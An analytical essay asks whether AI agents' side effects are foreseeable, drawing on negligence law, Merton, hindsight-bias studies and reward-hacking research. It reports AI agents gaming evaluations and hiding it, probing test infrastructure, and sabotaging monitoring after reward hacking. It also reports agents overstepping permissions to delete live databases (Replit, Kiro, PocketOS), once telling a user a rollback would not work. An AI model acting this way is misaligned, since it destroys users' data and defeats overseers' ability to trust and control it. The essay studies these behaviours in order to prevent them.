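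The information needed to foresee an agent's side effects may be divided among several people. The manager who sets the savings target may not know where the backups are, while the database team knows but has never heard of the target. Neither alone could foresee the loss, but the company could have foreseen it by asking the database team before giving an agent the power to delete its volumes. Such foresight is harder to expect when the information is divided among separate companies, as in the PocketOS case, because there may be no company in a position to ask the others the right question.

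The date matters because knowledge changes. When the Privy Council returned to the Sydney fire in 1966, Lord Reid wrote that "we now know" such oil can ignite in the open. The ship's engineers could not have used that knowledge in 1951. A company that gave a coding agent an account-wide token in 2023 had less information about the risk than one that did so after reading about PocketOS in April 2026. But if a company keeps an agent running after setting it up, it should act on what it learns later, so the relevant date is the last point at which it could have prevented the harm.

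### How likely the effect must be

The outcome of a case can depend on how probable an effect must be to count as foreseeable. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued over the same spill. This time the trial judge found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have regarded a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, so he ruled that it was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council disagreed, and the shipowners won.

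The evidence had changed because different plaintiffs were suing. In the first case they were the wharf's owners, who had resumed welding while oil surrounded the wharf. If they had proved that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, the defence could have replied that the owners' manager should have foreseen it too. Under the law of New South Wales at the time, sharing the blame would have defeated their whole claim. The two rulings therefore reflect what each set of plaintiffs could prove without hurting their own case more than they reflect the properties of furnace oil.

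Lord Reid held that a reasonable person would neglect a small but real risk only for "some valid reason", such as the considerable expense of removing it. So no single probability threshold determines whether a harm counts as foreseeable for practical purposes, because smaller risks deserve attention when the harm would be worse or the precaution is cheaper.

In the storage example, the two volumes cost $3,400 a month, so keeping them for two more days would have cost about $227. If losing the backups would cost the company $1 million, and the delay would reliably prevent that loss, the delay is worth paying for whenever the chance of losing them exceeds 227 in a million, or about 1 in 4,400. An engineer could think the agent very unlikely to delete the backups and still have no good reason to skip the delay.

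### Excusable ignorance and failure to look

People fail to anticipate the effects of their actions for different reasons, some of which excuse them more than others. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton listed the main reasons in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* counts five, of which ignorance and error are the most pervasive. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, also lists complexity separately.

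Ignorance comes first because Merton called the existing state of knowledge the "most obvious limitation" on anticipating consequences, in a passage quoted in Chopra's *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*. Ignorance is a good excuse when nobody could have known better, or when finding out would have taken more effort than it was worth. Merton accepted that people who investigated every possible consequence would have no time to do anything else. The wharf manager in Sydney could fairly use this excuse. When he saw the oil, he stopped the welding and asked the manager of the oil company's wharf whether it was safe to continue. He started again only after being reassured, and told his men to keep burning material out of the water. An engineer who could have asked a colleague where the backups were, but didn't, has a much weaker excuse.

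Complexity can excuse someone who looked for side effects and missed one, if too many factors interacted for anyone to predict it. But complexity can also be a reason for caution. An engineer who knows that nobody understands how the parts of a company's storage depend on each other has good reason not to let an agent delete any of them immediately.

Merton used "error" to mean faulty reasoning, such as assuming that whatever worked before will work again. An engineer makes this mistake if an agent has safely cleared out test volumes for a month and the engineer then runs it on live ones without checking how they differ. People usually make this error because they don't check, although even careful people sometimes reason badly.

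Merton's third cause, the "imperious immediacy of interest", means wanting a result so much that one doesn't consider what else the action will do. An example is a manager who cares only about getting the bill under $9,000 by Friday, and this hardly excuses the manager for overlooking side effects. Much the same applies to people who act on a basic value without considering the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose demand for hard work and thrift produced wealth that undermined the austere life it prescribed.

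Merton's last cause of unanticipated consequences is a public prediction that fails to come true because it changes what people do. If an engineer warns that an agent may delete the backups, and a colleague responds by moving them to a volume that the agent then deletes, the engineer did not fail to look for side effects, though the colleague may have.

### Hindsight bias

People who judge after an incident whether it was foreseeable already know what happened, and psychologists have measured how much this distorts their judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read no ending, while others read one of four possible endings, so most of them read a false one. All then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. Students who had read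 no ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those who had read that the British won. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and their estimates were still distorted.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether hindsight affects judgments of negligence. One group acted as officials at a hearing and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% thought the danger was great enough to justify it. A second group acted as jurors and considered parallel evidence, but were told that the city had declined the precaution and a flood had caused damage. In this group, 57% found the city negligent. A third group received instructions designed to counteract hindsight, but its verdicts did not differ significantly from the second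 group's.

The flood experiment used one invented case, and its jurors did not discuss their verdicts as real juries do. Still, most of them blamed the city even though it had done what about three quarters of people would have advised. The Privy Council held in 1961 that responsibility depends on the foresight of the reasonable man and "not the hindsight of a fool", but the experiment suggests that telling people this does not stop hindsight from affecting their verdicts.

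Changing one's mind after an event can be rational. Someone who hears that a bridge has collapsed has some reason to think it was weaker than it looked, but would be mistaken to conclude that it must have looked weak beforehand.

### A fair test

A fairer test would rely on evidence that existed before the event, starting with what the developer wrote down. Such evidence includes design documents, test results, user complaints and precautions already in place. In the rat case, the employer's witnesses testified that they had repeatedly told staff not to use gasoline, and the court treated this as evidence that the employer expected them to use it. Similarly, in the PocketOS case, somebody at Railway had evidently foreseen that customers would delete volumes by mistake, because the dashboard had a 48-hour delay. Railway later extended the delay, which shows that the precaution was feasible,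 but not that the need for it had been obvious.

A large developer's files may contain a warning about nearly everything, and the one that came true will stand out in hindsight. Investigators should therefore ask how many other warnings seemed equally serious at the time. They should also avoid rewarding developers for writing nothing down. If a competent developer would have tested whether an agent could delete data, the lack of a test report counts against a company that skipped the test.

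Known earlier cases show that a type of harm is more than conceivable, even if the new harm would come about differently. The PocketOS deletion should worry anyone whose agent has similar powers, even if that agent runs on a different model and uses different commands. How much an earlier case matters depends on whether the agents had similar incentives and permissions, and whether a competent developer would have heard of it. The lack of such a case proves little about a new kind of product, because the first accident of any type has no precedent.

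The precautions that comparable developers take can show that they recognised a danger and could feasibly address it. For example, the Model Context Protocol's cautious defaults for tools show that its designers had thought about careless deletions. Following common practice is weaker evidence in a developer's favour, because a whole industry can be careless.

The flood experiment also suggests a way to weigh this evidence. Investigators could give the documents to engineers who do not know what happened, mixed with documents from similar projects where nothing went wrong. The engineers would list the dangers they considered serious and the precautions they would pay for. If most of them recommended a precaution against a danger that included the actual harm, investigators would have good grounds for calling the harm foreseeable. This would be difficult after a famous incident, because most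 suitable engineers would have read about it. It would work best if the developer asked for the review before releasing the agent, when nobody could know the outcome.

In the storage example, the savings target and the agent's credentials would probably be enough to make reviewers ask for a delay.

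## Specification gaming: what an agent's incentives allow one to predict

Premise 1 is that agents pursuing a measured objective tend to take unintended routes when those routes score well. If so, a developer can learn something about an agent's likely side effects just by reading its objective. Most of the evidence concerns specification gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or a test score, and which evaluators often call cheating.

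### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare policies, which are complete rules for what an agent does in each situation. Let *T*(π) be the total that a policy π can expect to earn under the true reward, meaning one that captures everything the designer wants. Let *P*(π) be its expected total under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

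*T*(π) < *T*(π′) but *P*(π) > *P*(π′).

An agent that switched from π′ to π would raise its score and leave the designer worse off. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a higher-scoring policy never leaves the designer worse off.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, who rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is safe, because any plan with a higher score cleans at least one more rewarded room, and neglecting the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. Rewarding only the attic is not safe, because the robot then scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

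A proxy that covers every room can also fail if it assigns the rooms the wrong values. Suppose the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, and the robot earns one point per room. The robot scores 2 for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen alone, but the owner values the pair at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. If the kitchen had been worth 2, the same proxy would have been unhackable.

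Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy rewards are safe for agents that can randomise their actions. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. The proof relies on expected total reward being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Outside these two cases, some small shift in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, and an agent that randomises can make the shift as small as necessary. Considering only policies that come close to maximising the proxy doesn't help. With a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that does more than copy the true ranking always exists, though designers still have to find it.

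This result is weaker than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any reversed pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable because the robot could in principle wash dishes badly and solve climate change, but nobody expects it to learn to do that while training to wash plates. The theorem gives a developer reason to doubt any score, but no estimate of how likely or how serious the gaming will be.

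*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what people usually mean by gaming, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it formally. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the job, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking is possible if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the storage example, the reference policy might be how the company's engineers used to trim the bill by hand. Deleting large, unread volumes is usually a sensible way to save money, so the bill is a reasonable proxy. An agent that deletes the only backups to reduce the bill still does worse than the engineers would have.

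Nearly every proxy has some flaw, so it would be unfair to blame a developer merely for writing a flawed one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a similar point. It compares rewards with contracts, which cannot provide for every situation, and urges researchers to see misspecified rewards as "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering". But because such flaws are so common, they are also easier to foresee. A developer who knows that every objective leaves something out has little excuse for giving an agent wide powers as if its objective were complete.

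### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that keeps changing the world to raise a proxy for what people value. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes. If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

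Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they reward the system for revenue and engagement. In the simulation, the total value to the designers rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes they choose.

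An omitted attribute may do little harm at its minimum if that minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need two more conditions to prove that people end up arbitrarily badly off. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the last and is harder to obtain.

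Unlike their robot, the storage agent has a target. An agent told to bring the bill under $9,000 gains nothing by continuing once the bill is $8,600, while an agent told to make the bill as low as possible would gain from deleting every volume it could. A developer can see this difference in the wording of the instruction. However, the agent with a target still deleted the backups, because that was a convenient way to reach it. The theorem describes the end result of unlimited optimisation, and an agent can do serious damage long before reaching that point.

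### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to work out an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram, without knowing any of the numbers. The diagram has one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for its score (the "utility") and a third for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

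A diagram of the storage example would begin with the agent's decision about which volumes to delete. An arrow runs from the decision to the volumes that remain, another from those volumes to the monthly bill, and a third from the bill to the agent's score. The remaining volumes also affect whether the company can restore its database after a failure, so a separate arrow runs from them to "ability to restore". No arrow leaves that node, because the score takes no account of it:

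- deletion decision → remaining volumes → monthly bill → score
- remaining volumes → ability to restore

An agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over something if controlling it is a means to a better score. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the score. The remaining volumes and the bill are both on such a path, so the agent may have reason to control them. The ability to restore is not, so the agent has no incentive to destroy or protect it.

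Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition leaves out side effects like this one, even if every optimal policy causes them. A developer can still use the diagram to look for them by following the arrows that branch off the path to the score. If the agent has reason to change something, whatever else depends on it is at risk. This search covers only the nodes that somebody thought to include, so it finds the ability to restore only if that is in the diagram.

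The diagram also helps explain why the agent didn't check what the volumes contained. Information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it could lead to a better score. Once the agent knows what a volume costs, learning that it is a backup doesn't help the agent lower the bill. A more capable agent with the same objective and no other concerns would have no reason to check either.

Suppose the company instead calculated the score from a billing report that the agent could edit. A new path would run from the agent's decision through the report to the score, bypassing the actual bill, and the agent would have an incentive to falsify the report. Everitt and colleagues found a similar path in a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Posts influence users' opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the system may have an incentive to make its users' opinions more predictable. Rewarding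 it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original opinions would remove that incentive.

The method's two main limits are that someone must know what affects what, and that it cannot compare the strength of different incentives. A path shows that the agent would have an incentive under some set of numbers, but the incentive may be negligible under the real ones.

### A toy calculation

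A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what can make the incentive to game stronger or weaker. Suppose an agent earns 1 for an apparently finished task. It can work honestly, with a probability *h* of success, or try a gaming route that works 60% of the time. A checker catches gaming with probability *d*, in which case the agent earns nothing for the task and loses 1. The gaming route is then worth

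0.6(1 − *d*) − *d* = 0.6 − 1.6*d*,

and it beats honest work whenever *d* is below (0.6 − *h*)/1.6.

| Task | Honest success rate | Gaming pays better if the checker catches less than |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | about 6% of attempts |
| Hard | 10% | about 31% |
| Impossible | 0% | 37.5% |

If the checker catches one attempt in five, gaming is worth 0.28, less than the 0.5 an agent can expect from honest work on the moderate task but more than the 0.1 it can expect on the hard one. A developer who tests an agent only on tasks it does well may therefore see no gaming, while customers who give the same agent harder tasks see it often.

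The calculation assumes that gaming works equally well on every task, although a hard task may also be hard to fake. If gaming worked only 20% of the time on the impossible task, the threshold for that task would fall from 37.5% to about 17%. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves as if it maximises its expected score, which is an empirical question.

### The early cases

Specification gaming is older than language models. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that played a boat-racing game and went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of completing the course. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a collection of such cases in 2020. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes several of them. In one, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball fooled the human judge by hovering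 in front of the ball instead.

These cases show that gaming happens, but not how often, since nobody collects examples of agents that behaved as intended. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and others that comes closer to measuring the frequency. Pan and others built flawed rewards for nine settings, and training on them led to reward hacking in five. Because the flaws were deliberate, the result doesn't show how often gaming occurs with ordinary rewards.

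The old cases also differ from recent ones in what the agent knew. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that the boat agent had no idea what a race was or what its designers wanted. Specification gaming has continued even though a language model can usually explain what the user wants and so no longer has to rely on the literal objective.

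### How often language-model agents cheat

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models on cybersecurity tasks. In each task, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted it as cheating when a model broke the task's rules or left its defined scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model reviewed records of the five models' reasoning and actions, and AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts.

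The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for all five models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

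Asking the models about their behaviour was a poor way to detect cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal it either. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cases. In the toy calculation, a developer who relies on an agent's own account has a low *d*.

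AISI had misconfigured one task, making it impossible to solve. The model working on it was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. One would expect such behavior from the calculation when honest work cannot succeed, but a single case is weak evidence.

Other evaluators report very different rates. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's past test records in late 2025. On two widely used benchmarks, each type of cheating produced successful solutions in only 0.1% to 0.3% of the records. The figure was 4.8% on an internal test that asked models to exploit a particular software vulnerability, because some models instead crashed the server with a flood of traffic. These figures are also lower bounds, and they count only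 successful cheating, whereas AISI counted attempts.

In its 2025 report, METR found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. On one task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR also asked o3 to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. o3's program looked up the correct answer that the grader had already computed and returned it. It also disabled a step that the grader needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

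By June 2026, cheating could make a test nearly useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

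The highest rates of cheating come from tasks that no model can pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks that involved repairing real software projects with many files, but only 2.9% of those that were shorter programming puzzles.

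### Why the rates differ so much

Measured rates of gaming range from 0.1% to 76%, so it is hard to say how strongly agents tend to game their objectives. Some of the spread comes from different definitions and ways of counting, but the same model can also behave very differently from one test to another.

Agents probably cheat more when they can see and change more of the scoring. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set of tasks because it could read the entire scoring function, although those tasks may also have been harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, the rate of successful cheating fell almost to zero. This fits the causal diagrams, in which an agent that cannot see or reach the grader has fewer paths to its score.

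The evidence on difficulty is less consistent. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes gamed harder versions, as the toy calculation predicts. But Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible tasks when the original versions were easy. They suggest that a model has to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it. None of these impossible tasks could be completed honestly, so models probably cheated more on some because those were easier to fake, a factor the toy calculation held constant. Developers should therefore worry most about tasks that are hard to do and easy to fake, such as writing a convincing report of work that the agent couldn't finish.

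Instructions sometimes greatly reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues tested models on impossible puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. METR tested o3 on a task where it planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when METR told it not to cheat, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so small differences mean little, but none of its instructions came close to eliminating the cheating. One difference is that Zhong and colleagues' strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, while METR's prompts forbade or discouraged cheating without offering another way to finish.

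Greater capability doesn't reliably raise or lower the rate of specification gaming. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating from stronger models in general, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites a benchmark on which more capable models gamed less. A developer who replaces an agent's model with a more capable one therefore can't assume that the old rate still applies.

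### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The theories of Skalse, Zhuang and Everitt treat the agent as something that maximises a score. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to this in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". He argued that reward strengthens whatever patterns of computation led to it. A trained agent may therefore have habits that used to earn reward without wanting reward, much as someone whose parents praised them for tidiness may stay tidy when nobody is looking. If so, one cannot predict an agent's behaviour just by working out what would maximise its score.

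This is a good objection to the strongest reading of premise 1, that agents search for the highest-reward route in every new situation. But the premise requires only a tendency, which can come from habit. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, so it takes their cheating as evidence that they learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks.

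*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether training has this effect, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. Five of the settings were unrelated to coding. For example, a customer service agent could withhold the feedback link from angry customers. In a data-entry task, one of the articles the model had to summarise was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked little more than the format, and invented a summary.

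They then compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, as one would expect if models learn habits from coding-heavy training. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models got stuck before they could game. The researchers could not tell whether the later models had learned particular exploits or a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

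A model that learns to reward hack can also start to misbehave in ways that no score rewards. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model which had learned to reward hack in training became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A causal diagram of the deployed agent's task would not have shown the risk of such sabotage, because the cause was a different task during training.

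There is also some evidence that models can come to treat the score as something like a goal. Rogero reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research tested o3 on cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions, it favoured the grader more as training went on. This is consistent with Turner's argument, which is only that reward need not become the goal.

METR paid human testers more for better scores on the same tasks, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. A few others failed to start their clocks on time, a trick the models couldn't use. The testers had a similar incentive to the models, so an incentive alone doesn't produce gaming. The agent must also lack whatever stops most people from acting on it, such as honesty or fear of losing the job.

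A developer trying to predict side effects has reason to look at the incentives in an agent's training as well as those in its current task. A company that makes its own models can do this, but one that buys an agent to cut its storage bill usually cannot inspect the agent's training and has to rely on published tests or run its own.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Testing an agent a few hundred times may reveal nothing about a behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such behaviour from small samples. It estimates the probability that a model will misbehave in response to each request, because a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Much of the risk in a large deployment usually comes from the few requests most likely to elicit the behaviour.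 The highest probability among the requests, *p*, grows as their number increases, and −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behaviour once in 1,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 requests once in 100. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 3 to 2, or to two thirds of its value. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 1.33 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 0.89 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests could then expect at least one request in a large deployment to produce the behaviour fairly often.

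The forecasts were good enough to be useful. When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also tested whether instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. However, the model was answering artificial multiple-choice questions, and its answers may be a poor guide to what it would do with a command line.

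The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new purposes for a model, as they often do with agents. More importantly, somebody must first decide which behaviour to look for. The developer of the storage agent could use the method to estimate how often the agent would delete a backup, but only after realising that it might do so.

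### Predicting the type without the path

Incentives are most useful for predicting which way an agent will err. Anyone who rewards an agent for passing tests can predict that it may make them pass without fixing the program. This is more likely if the agent can edit the tests, if honest success is unlikely, if nobody checks the work closely, or if training rewarded similar shortcuts. A developer can check for most of these conditions before releasing the agent, and can therefore foresee a type of effect narrow enough to suggest a precaution.

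Such predictions can hold even if gaming is unlikely in any one run. At the lowest rate in AISI's study, 7.8%, the chance of at least one attempt in 50 independent runs would be about 98%. AISI's tasks are not typical office work, so a company would have to measure the rate on its own tasks. But premise 1 is plausible if "tend" means that gaming will probably occur over many runs, and false if it means that most agents game most of the time.

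An agent's objective reveals much less about how the agent will game it than about whether it will. In *ImpossibleBench*, some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a particular test and gave the answer it expected. One test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 passed it by creating an object that counts as equal to any text. A developer who had thought only of edited tests might have made the test files read-only, which would not have stopped GPT-5.

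How an agent achieves a high score sometimes depends on things that are not part of the objective. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2002 experiment in which researchers used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit that would generate an oscillating signal. The circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The researchers could have predicted from the objective alone that any source of oscillation would score well, but to predict this particular source, they would have had to consider what else was in the room.

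## Tools and environments: what the agent is able to affect

The circuit that picked up radio signals could do so only because computers were nearby. More generally, Premise 2 states that the ways an agent can affect things depend on its tools and surroundings, and that developers or deployers chose these or could have inspected them. The first claim is easy to support, but the second is less secure because an agent may cause harm through several companies' products.

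### The same objective in different environments

The storage agent's objective was to cut a monthly bill from $12,000 to under $9,000. In the table, that objective stays the same, and only what the agent can reach or what its tools report changes.

| Change to the tools or environment | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent can read the bill but cannot delete anything | A list of suggested deletions for somebody to review |
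| Its credentials cover only test volumes, which cost $1,000 a month in total | The bill stays at $11,000 or more, and the live data survive |
| Another department keeps its data in the same account | That department loses data without knowing that the agent exists |
| The tool that shows when anyone last read a volume breaks and returns "never" | The agent deletes volumes that people use every day |
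| The delete command works but returns an error message | The agent thinks it has saved nothing and deletes other volumes as well |

A developer who looked only at the objective could not tell these cases apart. The broken tools also show that an agent with suitable permissions can still cause harm if it receives false information.

Ezell and colleagues mention a real agent that had remote command-line access to its user's machine. It made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable. A chatbot running on the same model could only have suggested those changes.

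### Over-broad access

An agent has over-broad access when it can do more than its task requires. A well-known example occurred in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds software from users' descriptions. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

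Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit gave users no way to enforce it. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because the version of the app under development used the same database as the live one, a setup SaaStr's builders had never imagined. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that Lemkin recovered the lost data manually, although the agent had said that a rollback would not work.

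SFist (2025) reproduces posts in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said Replit had begun automatically separating development and live databases "to prevent this categorically". This change addresses a cause in the agent's environment, since with separate databases the same mistake would have deleted test data instead of live data.

Much of this was foreseeable. In *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, a Replit forum thread that began before the company offered separate databases, one user called separation "a basic thing" and another warned that an untested change could destroy live data. Replit also seems to have recognised the danger, since Plushcap's summary of a Replit post on safety lists separating databases among the measures the company was introducing. The post apparently dates from May 2025, because Neon, which supplied the technology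 for Replit's App History feature, linked to it when that feature launched, and Replit (2025) announced similar features in mid-May. If so, Replit had identified the right precaution about two months before the deletion but had not finished introducing it. In the meantime, it could easily have given users a clear warning that the agent worked on live data.

The separation is also less absolute than "categorically" suggests. According to Replit's documentation, users can still change the live database when they publish a new version of an app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets users try them on a copy first.

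Five months after the Replit deletion, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to Cost Explorer, a live system that customers use to track their cloud spending. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. The outage affected one region in mainland China.

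Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports Amazon's statement that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also cites the Financial Times, which reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineer had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

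These accounts disagree less than they appear to, because on both, the agent could do something it should not have been able to do alone. Amazon's explanation supports premise 2, since somebody at Amazon set those permissions and could have checked them. But the explanation doesn't show that AI was irrelevant. An engineer with permission to delete a live service would probably hesitate to delete it and rebuild it from scratch, and a script would do that only if somebody had written the command. An agent that chooses its own method may use any permission it has, including one the engineer has forgotten about.

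A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times afterwards that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", though hindsight may have influenced that judgement. Amazon's usual requirement for a second approval is better evidence of foreseeability, because it shows that the company already knew the danger of letting one person change a live system alone. The Replit deletion had also been international news. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

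It is harder to establish whether there was a pattern. The Financial Times described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents on a later series of incidents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that this reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

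### Irreversible actions

Excessive access does less damage when people can quickly undo what the agent does, which they could not in the PocketOS case. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how the agent deleted the live volume through Railway. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It searched for another access token, found one in an unrelated file, and took nine seconds to delete a volume that it apparently thought was part of the staging environment.

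PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. The day after the deletion, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been recovered.

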